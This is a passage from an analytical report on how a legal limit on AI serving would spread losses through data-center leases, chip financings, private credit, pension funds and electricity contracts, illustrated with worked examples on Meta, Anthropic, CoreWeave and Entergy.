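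The guarantee might not cover a legal limit. Meta's quarterly filing says payment is due if "we decide to terminate or not renew a lease" and "certain other conditions" are met, but does not list those conditions. If Meta declined to renew in 2033 because the law had made the campus useless, that would still be a decision. But if a court held that the law had ended the lease, Meta might argue that it had made no such decision. Bondholders would answer that the guarantee exists to replace lost rent. Meta's public summary doesn't settle the point, though the full contract may well do so.

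They could also disagree about the price. In the filing, Meta compares the floor with the property's fair value, while Van Nieuwerburgh describes a comparison with the sale proceeds. After a serving limit, those two amounts could be far apart. Suppose the floor is $25 billion, an appraiser who expects the government to relax the law values the campus at $20 billion, and the best bid is $12 billion. A fair-value guarantee would pay $5 billion, so the bondholders would have $17 billion including the sale proceeds and would be $7 billion short.

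Using the sale price creates the opposite problem. Meta says it does not control decisions about finding new tenants or selling the buildings. The party that does control them would have little reason to hold out for $15 billion instead of $12 billion if Meta had to make up the difference. Control of these decisions also determines whether the debt appears in Meta's accounts. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) reports that Meta's auditor, EY, accepted Meta's view but called the judgment "especially challenging".

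Blue Owl's protection is less certain than the bondholders'. Miller, relying on a Wall Street Journal report, writes that Meta would cover the bonds and Blue Owl's investment plus a profit. But the guarantee starts at about $28 billion and the bonds at $27.3 billion, which leaves about $0.7 billion for the owners, less than the roughly $2.5 billion Blue Owl paid for its stake. The shortfall could close if the guarantee falls more slowly than the debt.

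Meta may not want to leave even if it cannot use the whole campus, because the guarantee makes leaving expensive when the building is hard to sell. In the example, leaving in 2033 costs Meta $10 billion. Renewing for four years at the same rent costs $10.4 billion in present value at a 7 percent discount rate, and Meta would then face a smaller guarantee payment in 2037. If the floor had fallen to $21 billion by then and the sale price to $13 billion, that payment would be $8 billion, worth $6.1 billion in 2033. Renewing would therefore cost $6.5 billion more than leaving. Staying is worthwhile if four years' use of the campus, after the cost of new chips, is worth more than that to Meta. Without a limit, leaving would be free, so Meta would stay only if that use were worth at least $10.4 billion.

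An Oracle project in Michigan has a simpler arrangement. KBRA (2026), a rating agency, describes $14 billion of notes that finance a 974-megawatt campus. An Oracle subsidiary has leased the whole campus, and Oracle guarantees the leases. Oracle is building capacity there for OpenAI. If a serving limit left OpenAI unable to pay Oracle, Oracle would still owe the rent. Oracle's credit rating is much weaker than Meta's.

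### The chips leased to Anthropic

In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone completed a $35 billion financing of chips for Anthropic. A special-purpose vehicle (SPV) buys Google TPUs and leases them to Anthropic, and the chip designer Broadcom backs the senior debt, which is repaid first, according to The Next Web's *Apollo and Blackstone shop a $36bn debt deal* (2026). Capacity's *Inside the $35bn deal* (2026) reports that the chips will provide a gigawatt of computing at sites run by the data-center company Fluidstack.

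Milbank (2026), the investors' law firm, says the capacity is for both training and inference. That would weaken Anthropic's case if it pleaded frustration, since a serving limit would still allow training. A lease of this kind would also probably be a finance lease, in which case Anthropic would have to pay for every chip it had accepted.

If the whole $35 billion is debt at 7 percent interest, and the rent repays it in equal amounts over five years, Anthropic would owe about $8.5 billion a year. If half of the chips served users and a cut in serving idled half of those, Anthropic would pay about $2.1 billion a year for chips it could not use, unless it moved them to training.

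Whether Anthropic could afford this depends on the kind of limit. Under a cut, it could probably pay for some idle chips if developers collected the scarcity rent, but much less easily if the government did. A model ban might be the most dangerous limit for this lease because Anthropic's income depends heavily on its most capable models, even though a ban would do the least damage to chip owners in general.

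Suppose Anthropic stops paying after two years, when the vehicle still owes $22.4 billion and senior lenders hold 80 percent of the debt. Suppose also that the chips would sell for half their cost without a limit on serving, but for only a quarter of their cost with a limit.

| | Chips sell for | Broadcom pays | Junior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default without a limit | $17.5bn | $0.4bn | $4.5bn |
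| Default under a limit | $8.8bn | $9.2bn | $4.5bn |

The junior lenders lose everything in both cases, so Broadcom alone bears the limit's effect on the resale price. TPUs might sell for even less than a quarter of their cost, because far fewer companies are set up to run them than to run Nvidia's chips. Broadcom would also be selling fewer new chips at the time. Its guarantee would be backed partly by revenue from the market the law had just restricted, whereas Meta's is backed by advertising revenue.

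### CoreWeave and the loan that outlasts the customer

Before it went public in 2025, CoreWeave told investors that 96 percent of its 2024 revenue came from committed contracts. Most were take-or-pay, meaning customers must pay for the computing capacity whether or not they use it. These contracts would protect CoreWeave from a limit that let its data centers keep operating. If the law instead closed a data center, CoreWeave could not provide machines there, and its customers could stop paying.

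Microsoft provided about two thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, as Schmedders notes. Few companies are more likely to honor a contract, so this concentration helps CoreWeave until the contracts end, when it becomes a weakness. Van Nieuwerburgh expects a hyperscaler whose workload shrinks to move the remaining work from rented space into its own, and under a serving limit Microsoft would have idle machines of its own to fill before it renewed with CoreWeave.

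One of CoreWeave's loans runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it. Suppose CoreWeave borrowed $8 billion at 9 percent, to be repaid in equal amounts over six years, and its customers signed for four. CoreWeave would owe $1.8 billion a year, and would still owe $3.1 billion when the customers' contracts ended. At the chip rents of late 2026, it would easily find new customers for four-year-old accelerators. But if a cut in AI serving filled the market with idle chips, those accelerators might earn little more than the cost of their electricity.

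Nvidia has promised that until 2032 it will buy capacity CoreWeave cannot sell. If the customers in the example had signed at the end of 2026, their contracts would expire at the end of 2030, and Nvidia's promise would cover most of the two years when no customer contract backs the loan. Nvidia could lawfully use the machines for research and training.

CoreWeave valued Nvidia's order at an initial $6.3 billion when it disclosed the deal in September 2025, roughly 15 months of revenue at the company's 2025 rate. That would be plenty if one customer left, but it would cover little of the loss if most of CoreWeave's contracts expired while the limit was in force. Nvidia's own sales would be falling at the same time.

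Meta has promised to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity that its provider cannot sell to other customers. If a worldwide cut left the provider with no other buyers, Meta would owe the full amount while some of its own chips stood idle.

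## Which investors and lenders would absorb the losses?

Shareholders would absorb most of the losses from a serving limit, because a company must pay its lenders before its owners. Among lenders, private-credit funds would probably lose first, and much of their money comes from pension plans and endowments. Banks have generally lent on safer terms, but a freeze could leave them with loans to half-built data centers.

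### Who holds the debt

Private credit is lending by investment funds directly to companies, without a bank or a public bond sale. Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, mapped how it and other kinds of debt finance AI in a working paper, *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026). The amounts below come from Hepp's own summary, Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*

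| Type of debt | Amount | Main holders |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' ordinary bonds | about $520bn | Bond funds, insurers, pension funds |
| Project and data-center finance | about $250bn | Banks, bond funds, insurers |
| Private credit | about $200bn | Private-credit funds, with money from pension plans, endowments and insurers |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | about $60bn | Insurers and pension funds, mainly in the safer portions |
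| Loans secured on chips and other equipment | about $35bn | Private-credit funds and some pension managers |

The total is about $1.07 trillion. Almost half of it is hyperscalers' ordinary bonds, which would default only if a company such as Alphabet or Meta ran out of money. The private-credit figure is Hepp's estimate, since nobody publishes a total. The map also leaves out leases that have not begun, and its figures are going out of date quickly. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve put debt related to advanced computing at more than $680 billion by October 2026, compared with $130 billion for all of 2023.

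Losses on a loan can pass through several institutions before they reach the people who bear them. CoreWeave borrowed $7.5 billion from a group that included funds run by Blackstone, Magnetar and Carlyle. Another lender was CDPQ, which invests pension money for the Canadian province of Quebec. Schmedders also found about $40 million of CoreWeave bonds in a Fidelity mutual fund, where they made up more than 1.6 percent of the portfolio.

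If a loan like this fails, the kind of retirement plan determines who bears a pension manager's loss. If an employer has promised fixed pensions, the employer must eventually make up the shortfall, and in a public plan the money comes from taxpayers. Savers with individual retirement accounts bear the loss themselves. People who hold an insurer's annuities lose money only if the insurer fails, after its shareholders have lost everything.

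Many institutions are exposed to the same risk through several investments. A pension plan might hold Meta shares, a bond fund that bought debt on Meta's Hyperion campus, and a private-credit fund that lends to one of Meta's suppliers. Its accounts would list these under three different headings. S&P Global (2026) warns that data-center debt may look diversified even though much of it depends on the same few hyperscalers.

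Most pension plans would lose much more on AI-related shares than on private loans to data centers. Suppose a plan with $100 billion has $15 billion in these shares and $1 billion in these loans. If the shares fell by a third and the loans lost 40 percent, the plan would lose $5 billion on the shares and $0.4 billion on the loans.

### Hepp's stress test

Hepp used a stress test to estimate what investors would lose in a severe hypothetical shock. Hepp first traced which kinds of financing depend on the same customers and contracts, then assumed that investors come to see AI debt as much less safe and calculated how that would affect each kind of borrowing.

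Loans backed by shares react fastest. They usually limit the debt to a set fraction of the shares' value, so a borrower whose shares fall must repay some of the loan or pledge more collateral. With asset-backed debt, lenders revalue the chips or buildings and then lend a smaller fraction of their value. Project loans react more slowly. They get into trouble when the tenant weakens, the borrower breaches a loan condition, or the debt falls due and nobody will refinance it. Financially strong companies such as Microsoft mainly pay more for new borrowing.

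Under these assumptions, AI-related shares lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion in value, while lenders lose $60 billion to $140 billion. Hepp uses these figures to illustrate a severe case and gives no probability for it. Shareholders lose at least 100 times as much as lenders, partly because a data center's owner can keep paying its debts through a stock-market crash if the tenant is financially sound.

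Sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of governments, would therefore lose mainly on listed shares. Norway's fund owns shares in most of the world's large listed companies. If it held 1.2 percent of the companies in Hepp's test, it would lose $120 billion to $170 billion, more than all the lenders combined would lose. Sovereign funds are also moving money into private infrastructure, according to Universal Asset Owners' *Daily Brief*, so some would also lose as lenders to data centers or part-owners of them.

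The $60 billion to $140 billion in losses equals 6 to 13 percent of the debt on Hepp's map. If the hyperscalers repaid their own bonds in full, the losses would equal 11 to 26 percent of the remaining debt. Individual lenders' losses would vary widely around that average, because junior lenders lose everything before senior lenders lose anything.

Most junior debt belongs to private-credit funds and to funds that specialize in AI infrastructure. Hepp expects the permanent losses to end up with the pension plans and endowments that invest in these funds, and with insurers owned by private-equity firms. Individuals would bear a smaller part through business development companies (BDCs), American funds that lend to businesses and sell shares to the public. Banks and traditional insurers mostly hold senior debt, so they would lose less, though the market price of their holdings could still fall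 substantially.

Some chip suppliers have guaranteed other companies' debts. Hepp compares Broadcom, which has promised to cover losses on Anthropic's chips, to the bond insurers of 2008, which had guaranteed mortgage securities and weakened just as those securities failed. Broadcom's shareholders would be the first to bear the cost of any payment under the guarantee.

### How a legal limit differs from a fall in prices

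In July 2026 US lawmakers proposed letting the government shut down the most powerful AI models. Hepp mentions regulation of this kind as a possible trigger, since it could weaken demand for paid AI capacity, but the test models a change in investors' opinion. A change in the law would affect lenders differently, and in some cases would be worse for them.

Lenders normally rely on their borrowers not all failing at once. Suppose a fund has made ten equal loans to chip owners. In an ordinary year one borrower fails, the fund sells the chips for 70 percent of the debt, and it loses 3 percent of its money. Then a law halves AI serving and gives the permits to developers, so chip rents collapse. Five borrowers fail, their chips sell for only 30 percent of the debt because other lenders are selling too, and the fund loses 35 percent of its money.

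If the fund had borrowed half its money from a bank, its own investors would lose 70 percent of what they put in, and the bank would still get everything back. The bank would lose money only if the fund lost more than half its assets. This is the main reason to expect banks to lose less under a limit than the funds they lend to.

Lenders often give a struggling company more time, which makes sense if business is likely to recover while the collateral still works. Suppose chips have four years of useful life left and could earn $30 million a year to repay a $100 million loan. If a slump idles them for two years, the borrower can still repay $60 million, ignoring interest. If a serving limit idles them for all four years, the lender recovers nothing by waiting. But a legislature might repeal the limit after six months, so the lender would have to guess how soon repeal is likely before deciding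 whether to seize the chips or wait.

A limit could also hurt lenders badly without harming shareholders as a group, by creating winners and losers within the industry. In the earlier example, two campuses are each worth $6.2 billion before a law closes one and lets the other run in full. The open campus then rises to $12.2 billion and the closed one falls to $0.4 billion. Suppose lenders are owed $4 billion on each campus and no tenant's contract covers the loss.

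| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders of both campuses | $4.4bn | $8.2bn | gain of $3.8bn |
| Lenders to both campuses | $8.0bn | $4.4bn | loss of $3.6bn |
| Total | $12.4bn | $12.6bn | gain of $0.2bn |

The lenders lose 45 percent of their money even though the two campuses together are worth slightly more than before. They receive only their $4 billion from the open campus, however valuable it becomes, so its gains can't offset their losses on the closed one. Allianz's *The (A)iceberg beneath tech debt* similarly criticizes AI lending in general because shareholders keep the gains if the investment succeeds, while creditors face losses if it fails and earn under 1 percent a year on five-year bonds for taking the risk. This criticism applies much better to a limit that closes individual sites than to Hepp's scenario, where shareholders lose far more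 than creditors.

Under a freeze, losses would depend on whether a data center was finished, and lenders to a working site might be safer than before. Some investors already reason this way about local opposition to construction. Tom Murphy, who leads US investment-grade credit at the fund manager Columbia Threadneedle, told the Financial Times that the opposition makes operating data centers more valuable.

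Banks would be exposed to losses because they provide much of the money for construction and plan to sell the debt to longer-term investors later. The Financial Times reported in August that a bank group led by Morgan Stanley planned to do this with $15 billion of debt on a Texas campus that Anthropic will rent. Google's backing for that project starts only when the campus is finished. If a freeze began during construction, the banks might hold a large loan on a site that could not legally serve anyone, with no support from Google and few buyers for the debt.

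A severe limit could therefore cost lenders more than Hepp's upper figure. If the hyperscalers' bonds paid in full but the other $545 billion on the map lost an illustrative 30 percent, the loss would be about $164 billion. The actual loss rate would probably be lower while tenants still owed rent, and would rise as their leases ended.

The total value of shares could fall by trillions of dollars even under a freeze that stranded almost nothing. Share prices include expected profits from data centers that haven't been built, and a freeze would remove many of those profits. Hepp's figure for the loss in share value, $10 trillion to $14 trillion, is more than ten times the roughly $880 billion that would be lost on existing sites in the worst version of a cut. Investors would feel poorer by the larger amount, but most of the difference is expected profit rather than money already spent on chips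 and buildings.

### The credit retreat of autumn 2026

The second half of 2026 gave some evidence of how trouble spreads through AI debt when no law limits AI serving. By August, banks had spent months looking for buyers for more than $50 billion of construction debt on data centers that Oracle will rent. In October, the prices of many AI bonds fell together. The Financial Times collected the prices below, and 赵 relayed them in *不只是Coreweave，数据中心债券正遭到“集体抛售”*.

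| Debt | Who rents the site | Price per $100 of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Hyperion campus | Meta | about $92 |
| Hut 8 data center, Texas | Nvidia | about $92 |
| QTS data center, Georgia | Microsoft | below $88 |
| Oracle campus, Michigan | Oracle | $87 |
| CoreWeave's own bonds | – | below $80 |

When a bond's price is below $100, anyone who sells it gets less, and the borrower would have to offer higher interest on new debt. Investors who keep the bond until the borrower repays it have not yet taken a loss. The yield on CoreWeave's bonds, the annual return a buyer would earn at the current price, passed 15 percent on October 14. The company's shares fell about 15.5 percent the same day (Phillips and Peck, 2026, *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, Axios).

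An interest rate of 15 percent instead of 9 percent on the $8 billion CoreWeave loan in the earlier example would raise the annual payments from $1.8 billion to $2.1 billion. Loans secured on chips would probably carry a rate below 15 percent, but the example shows why a company that must keep borrowing can get into trouble before it loses any customers. CoreWeave's chief executive told staff that the market was acting irrationally and that the business was sound.

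The causes are disputed. The Financial Times pointed to OpenAI's postponed stock-market listing, its disclosure of lower revenue than investors expected, and slower growth at Anthropic. Phillips and Peck found the immediate cause hard to identify and noted that government bond yields had jumped that morning after bad inflation figures. Some of the decline in the table was therefore unrelated to AI, because long-term bonds lose value whenever interest rates rise. A bond with Hyperion's interest rate and maturity would fall from $100 to about $92 if yields rose by one percentage point.

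The bond manager Pimco put about $18 billion into Hyperion's debt and $10 billion into Oracle's Michigan campus, then cut both holdings by about half while prices were still high, according to a Bloomberg article summarized by 杨 in *报道：AI融资弄潮儿Pimco见好就收，砍半Meta和甲骨文债券仓位，躲过大跌*. Other investors took on the loss that Pimco's clients avoided. The roughly $9 billion of Hyperion bonds that Pimco sold was worth about $0.7 billion less than face value by mid-October. Pimco also declined several later AI deals, though it took $4 billion of a financing for SpaceX.

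At the end of October S&P changed its outlook on Meta from stable to negative, meaning it could downgrade Meta within two years. IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026) reports that S&P expected Meta's debt to rise from about 0.1 times its yearly earnings in 2025 to more than 1.0 times in 2027. Schmedders notes that S&P then made the same change to the two vehicles that borrowed to build Meta's campuses in Louisiana and Texas. S&P's view of Meta therefore also affected roughly $40 billion of debt that Meta doesn't count as its own. The consequences were mild because Meta kept its AA- rating and would still be a very safe borrower one step lower.

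Borrowing became harder in November. Banks tightened their terms even for projects with a hyperscaler's guarantee, according to a Reuters report relayed by The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026). QTS, a data-center company owned by Blackstone, hoped to raise about $800 million but raised only about $300 million. Some investors thought the interest rate was too low, and others had already bought so much QTS debt that they could not easily take more, according to Bloomberg's account in Ad Valorem's *QTS Cuts Its AI Debt Sale By About 60%* (2026).

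All of this happened without a major AI customer defaulting. A binding serving limit would give investors a much clearer reason to sell, and rating agencies would have to review every AI borrower in the same week. Companies that needed to refinance soon would be in danger first, even if their current customers kept paying.

### What central banks have tested

The European Central Bank (ECB) simulated a severe private-credit shock in May 2026. It began with direct losses on private loans, added losses on loans to software companies, and ended with a general fall in financial markets (Insurance Journal, 2026). In the simulation, euro-area pension funds lost 5 to 6 percent of their total assets and insurers lost about 4 percent (The Portugal Post, 2026). Banks lost at most 1.3 percent of their equity (Shaping Tomorrow, *Off the Books*, 2026).

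The gap between banks and pension funds is wider than it appears from these percentages. If a bank's equity equals 7 percent of its assets, a loss of 1.3 percent of equity is less than 0.1 percent of assets. By contrast, an insurer whose equity equals 10 percent of its assets would lose 40 percent of that equity if its assets fell by 4 percent, unless its policyholders shared the loss. It would probably survive, but with much less room to absorb another shock.

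The ECB found that the euro area's direct exposure to private credit is too small to threaten the financial system on its own, according to Newsquawk's *ECB Financial Stability Review*. A serving limit would therefore do the most harm in Europe if investors reacted by selling shares and risky bonds of all kinds.

By November the ECB was more worried about AI in particular. Its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) said that banks had no material exposure to a fall in AI assets but could still suffer through their strong links with other financial firms. It also found AI financing opaque, because AI companies own parts of one another and promise to buy one another's products. Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) explains that European investors are also directly exposed, since American technology companies now sell bonds in euros.

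Other institutions have mostly described the risk without estimating the losses. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements, a bank owned by central banks, calls leases such as Hyperion's "shadow borrowing" because they work much like debt but stay off the technology company's balance sheet. In April the International Monetary Fund flagged the circular financing between AI companies and their suppliers. The Bank of England is running a scenario exercise on private markets, but the full results are not due until the second quarter of 2027.

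*Scenario Analysis* (2026), from MSCI, which sells indexes and risk models, comes closer to what a single institution would experience. One scenario starts with problems in private credit, and the other with investors losing confidence in hyperscalers' bonds. Both assume high inflation and weak growth, and in both the model portfolio loses about 11 percent. In the hyperscaler scenario, the losses come mainly from shares and from high-quality bonds, which many investors consider the safer part of their holdings.

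### Would the losses be gradual?

Hepp argues that losses on AI debt would probably emerge slowly, through a series of delayed projects and failed refinancings instead of a single crash. Investors in most AI lenders cannot withdraw their money quickly, so the lenders aren't forced to sell. The banks that failed in 2008, by contrast, depended on short-term loans that their own lenders could refuse to renew overnight. AI lenders' loans also rarely trade, and the lenders can renegotiate with borrowers in private and revalue their holdings only occasionally.

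For example, many unlisted BDCs let investors withdraw only about 5 percent of the fund each quarter. If everyone asked to leave at once, most would have to wait years. The limit protects the fund from having to sell its loans in a hurry, but it traps investors and makes losses hard to see. A finance lecturer quoted in Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Private credit is cracking, but pension funds aren't blinking* said that the quality of private loans often stays unclear for five or six years.

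Markets may also partly correct themselves. Pimco expects borrowing costs on AI bonds to ease as companies build fewer data centers and issue less debt, according to 观点新媒体's *Pimco：数据中心建设放缓 AI债券利差或收窄* (2026). A freeze would cut the supply of new bonds even more sharply, which would support the price of debt on sites already running.

The argument that losses would appear slowly is weaker if a law causes them. A fund manager can say for several quarters that a borrower's problems are temporary, but an auditor would find that hard to accept after a law had banned the borrower's main business for ten years. Shares and public bonds would fall on the day of the announcement, or perhaps earlier, if a bill looked likely to pass. Private funds would follow over the next few quarters, faster than in Hepp's account.

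A banking crisis on the scale of 2008 still looks unlikely. Hepp's upper estimate of $140 billion is about 8 percent of a private-credit market that 杨 puts at more than $1.8 trillion, and hyperscalers with large profits from other businesses owe much of the rent that backs the loans. Insurers owned by private-equity firms are a bigger concern because they hold junior debt and have promised fixed incomes to retirees. Banks with unsold construction loans are also a bigger concern if the law freezes serving while the data centers they financed are half built.

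## Who would pay for power plants and grid lines built for data centers?

Technology companies would pay first if a serving limit left power plants and grid lines underused, because their contracts usually require minimum payments for 12 to 20 years. But gas plants and transmission lines last 30 years or more. Where a regulated utility has built them, households and other businesses would probably pay once those contracts end. If competing companies own the plants, their shareholders would take the loss, and household electricity bills might fall.

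### Three ways to get power

A data-center company can get power from a generator under a long-term contract, from a regulated utility, or from a plant at its own site.

| Arrangement | Who pays while the contract lasts | Who bears any remaining cost |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase contract with a generator | The technology company, which can resell the power | The generator's shareholders and lenders |
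| Regulated utility service | The technology company, up to its minimum bill | The utility's other customers, unless the regulator makes shareholders pay |
| Plant at the site | The technology company or the plant's owner, depending on their contract | The plant's owner |

A regulated utility has a monopoly in its area and must serve everyone there. In return, the regulator sets rates that let the utility recover its prudent spending, plus a profit on the part it has not yet recovered. If a large customer leaves, the utility can ask to raise everyone else's rates. A generator in a competitive market has no captive customers and has to accept the market price.

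### Microsoft and the Crane nuclear plant

In September 2024 Constellation, the largest owner of US nuclear plants, announced that Microsoft would buy power for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Constellation had closed the 835-megawatt reactor in 2019 because the reactor was losing money. The company planned to spend about $1.6 billion to restart it as the Crane Clean Energy Center, and now expects the restart in 2027.

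The price is confidential. If it is $100 per megawatt-hour and the reactor runs 90 percent of the time, Microsoft pays about $660 million a year. Crane feeds the regional grid, so it can keep selling power even if Microsoft's data centers need less. Microsoft would resell the surplus at the market price. If a serving limit lowers that price from $60 to $45, it costs Microsoft about $100 million a year. Over 20 years, at a 7 percent discount rate, the present value of that loss is roughly $1 billion.

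Constellation would bear a loss only if Microsoft defaulted, if the contract allowed an exit after a change in law, or after the contract ended. The contract ends in about 2047, but Constellation plans to run the reactor until at least 2054. Local households are not committed to paying for the reactor, although the US Department of Energy has lent Constellation $1 billion to restart it.

### Entergy's gas plants for Meta

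Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana will take regulated service from Entergy Louisiana, which is building three gas plants with a combined capacity of 2,262 megawatts. The plants will cost $3.2 billion, part of an Entergy investment of about $5 billion. The state's regulator voted four to one in August 2025 to approve the project, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025).

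The transcript of that hearing (Louisiana Public Service Commission, 2025) gives the main terms. Meta's contract lasts 15 years, to 2041. During that time, its minimum bill covers the full yearly cost of the three plants, including any construction overruns. If Meta leaves early, it owes a termination fee based on the plants' originally projected cost, and the parent company guarantees payment.

The plants will still have more than half their lives ahead of them when the contract expires. Kunkel (2025), in *Direct Testimony and Exhibits of Catherine Kunkel*, examined a draft of the contract on behalf of two groups opposed to the plan. The draft's first term ended on November 30, 2041. Entergy expected two plants to open in December 2028 and the third a year later, and it spreads their cost over 30 years. By the end of the term, two plants will be 13 years old and the third will be 12. If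 they cost the same and depreciate evenly, the share still to recover is:

(17 + 17 + 18) ÷ (3 × 30) = 58 percent, or about $1.85 billion

Entergy's witness gave a lower figure, 48 percent, because it covered everything customers pay for the plants over 30 years. Those payments include a return on the cost not yet recovered, and that return is highest when the plants are new. If the return is 9 percent a year before tax, 44 percent of the payments for capital would remain in 2041. Maintenance costs, which usually grow as plants age, probably explain much of the difference between 44 and 48 percent.

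Other customers are better protected if Meta quits early than if it lets the contract expire, because Meta owes no termination fee after 2041. But an early exit could still leave up to $640 million outside the fee if the plants cost 20 percent more than planned. The commission's consultant said that Entergy had tried and failed to close this gap in its negotiations with Meta.

The power contract also makes it more expensive for Meta to abandon Hyperion. Meta can leave the buildings in 2033, but eight more years of capital charges on the gas plants would come to about $2.5 billion at the same 9 percent return. Meta would have to pay those charges, or the termination fee, unless a new occupant took over the contract.

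Some costs fall on other customers from the start. Entergy proposed that all its customers share the cost of a transmission line and substation upgrades, priced at nearly $550 million. BizMagSB reports that Entergy has also reserved space on a gas pipeline until January 2048, six years after Meta's first term ends. The pipeline will supply other plants too.

As with rent, a serving limit might not excuse Meta from its minimum bill, since paying it would remain legal. But the full contract is not public, and Entergy claims it can amend the contract without the commission's permission if it gives notice, according to News From The States. If Entergy loses money by managing the contract imprudently, the commission can still refuse to let it recover the loss, leaving Entergy's shareholders to pay.

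### Would anyone else need the power?

Larry Hand, an Entergy vice president, told the commission that other customers would be glad to have the plants if Meta left, and called them "half paid for generators" and a gift from Meta. By 2041, about 27,000 megawatts of the region's existing gas capacity will be at least 30 years old, and more than a third of that will be over 55. Meta's plants could replace 8 percent of the 27,000 megawatts.

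Utilities also argue that a large customer lowers other customers' bills by sharing fixed costs. Entergy makes this case for a second Meta agreement, which it expects to save other customers an additional $2 billion. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $3 billion a year. A data center joins, adding $700 million a year for the plants and lines it needs and paying $900 million a year. The other customers save $200 million a year, or about 7 percent of the original fixed costs. If the data center left and nobody else bought its power, they would have to cover the full $3.7 billion a year, 23 percent more than before it came.

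Kunkel doubts that other customers will need the plants built for Meta at the right moment. Entergy based its claim that they will on one demand forecast, which was higher than an independent forecast for the region. Meta has to give only 12 months' notice that it won't renew, but Entergy needs about 40 months to build a gas plant, so Entergy might have nearly finished a replacement before it learned that it could use Meta's plants instead. If Meta renewed for five years and left in 2046, the replacements would already be running.

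If Congress enacted a serving limit in 2027, Entergy would have years to cancel or delay the replacements, so the short notice period would matter much less. But other data centers would also give up power, which would lower the price of any surplus. Kunkel found that customers would lose a little if capacity sold for what a new plant needs to break even, and much more if it sold for half that.

The potential surplus is also growing. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta agreed in March 2026 to pay for seven more gas plants, which would bring the total to ten plants and 7.5 gigawatts, more than 30 percent of Louisiana's existing capacity. If Meta gave up all 7.5 gigawatts in 2041, the surplus would equal more than a quarter of the old capacity Hand expects the region to replace. The additional 5,200 megawatts would cost $7.4 billion at the first three plants' price per megawatt, and newer plants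 have been more expensive. The application was still pending in August, with a trial due in October, according to a Louisiana Public Service Commission (2026) transcript.

### A power plant at the site

Microsoft has announced a 2-gigawatt campus near Pecos, Texas, and a deal with the oil company Chevron for up to 2.67 gigawatts of gas power at the site, according to Data Center World's *Data Center Digest*. The plant would be behind the meter, meaning it would supply the campus directly instead of through a utility.

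At Entergy's cost per megawatt, 2.67 gigawatts of gas plants would cost about $3.8 billion. If Microsoft's power use fell, it would still have to pay Chevron if it has promised fixed payments for the capacity, but Chevron would lose income if Microsoft pays only for the power it takes. Either way, utility customers would not have to make up the difference.

However, a plant without a grid connection would be harder to reuse than Entergy's plants because it could not sell surplus power to anyone else. It may also need more generating capacity to meet the same demand. Hand estimated that an isolated site might need twice as much to match the grid's reliability, since it has no other plants to rely on during repairs. The owner could sell some of the turbines while they are scarce, but a national limit would also reduce demand for turbines.

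### Minimum bills in Ohio

Many utilities are trying to protect customers other than data centers with tariffs, which are published rates and conditions that apply to every customer in a category. In July 2025 Ohio's utility regulator ordered AEP Ohio to adopt one for data centers (PUCO, 2025). AEP Ohio delivers electricity but does not own power plants, so the tariff mainly protects other customers from the cost of new grid lines.

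AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, the company's summary of the rules, describes contracts for new data centers of 25 megawatts or more. Each contract lasts eight years after a start-up period of up to four years. The customer must pay for up to 85 percent of its reserved capacity, even if it uses less. The law firm Vorys puts the earlier minimum at 65 percent.

Under the formula, smaller sites must pay for a smaller share of their capacity. A site with more than 75 megawatts must pay for 57.5 megawatts plus everything above 75, up to the ceiling of 85 percent of its capacity. A site reaches that ceiling at about 117 megawatts, while a 50-megawatt site pays for 72.5 percent.

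Assume a campus reserves 200 megawatts and grid charges are $10 per kilowatt per month. It must pay for at least 170 megawatts, or $20.4 million a year, even if it uses less. Without that minimum, it would owe only $12 million if a cut in serving halved its electricity use to 100 megawatts. The extra $8.4 million would help pay for lines that households might otherwise have to fund. That amount would hardly matter to the owner of a campus with $2.5 billion of yearly revenue, as in the earlier example.

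Over a 12-year contract with the slowest permitted start, this campus would owe at least $221 million. A customer without a strong credit rating and plenty of cash must provide a guarantee or collateral for half the total, here about $110 million. If a limit bankrupted a neocloud, AEP Ohio could use the collateral without waiting for the bankruptcy court to divide up the company's remaining assets.

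A customer can leave five years after the start-up period ends if it pays an exit fee equal to three years of minimum charges. Only three years of the contract remain at that point, so leaving costs as much as staying. A customer can also ask AEP Ohio to transfer up to a quarter of its reserved capacity to another data center, but few would want it under a nationwide cut.

AEP Ohio's summary of its tariff contains no exception for a legal limit on AI. The customer must pay the minimum "regardless of the customer choosing to curtail, reduce, suspend or terminate service." A data-center company might argue that it did not choose to cut back, because a new law forced it to. The utility could reply that the law restricted serving AI rather than buying power, and that its lines were still available. The utility's position looks stronger, but the full tariff and the signed contract would decide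 the outcome, and the regulator could revise the tariff.

The rules also leave gaps by exempting smaller data centers and those that already had service or a contract, although a pending rate case could change the second exemption. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the settlement behind the tariff and proposed an alternative that would have put more of the cost on households, according to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026). Manufacturers objected too, and an expert for their trade group testified that the tariff could itself create several billion dollars in new customer costs, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025). The association points out that guaranteed minimum payments raise AEP's revenue, which may encourage it to build more than customers need.

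### The federal rules of 2026

The US government regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, while states set most retail rates. On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six regional grid operators to justify or rewrite their rules for connecting large users. They also had to explain how they would keep costs from shifting to other customers. The Energy Secretary had suggested a uniform rule requiring large users to pay for all the network upgrades they needed, but FERC declined to take over the process from the regions, Latitude Media reported.

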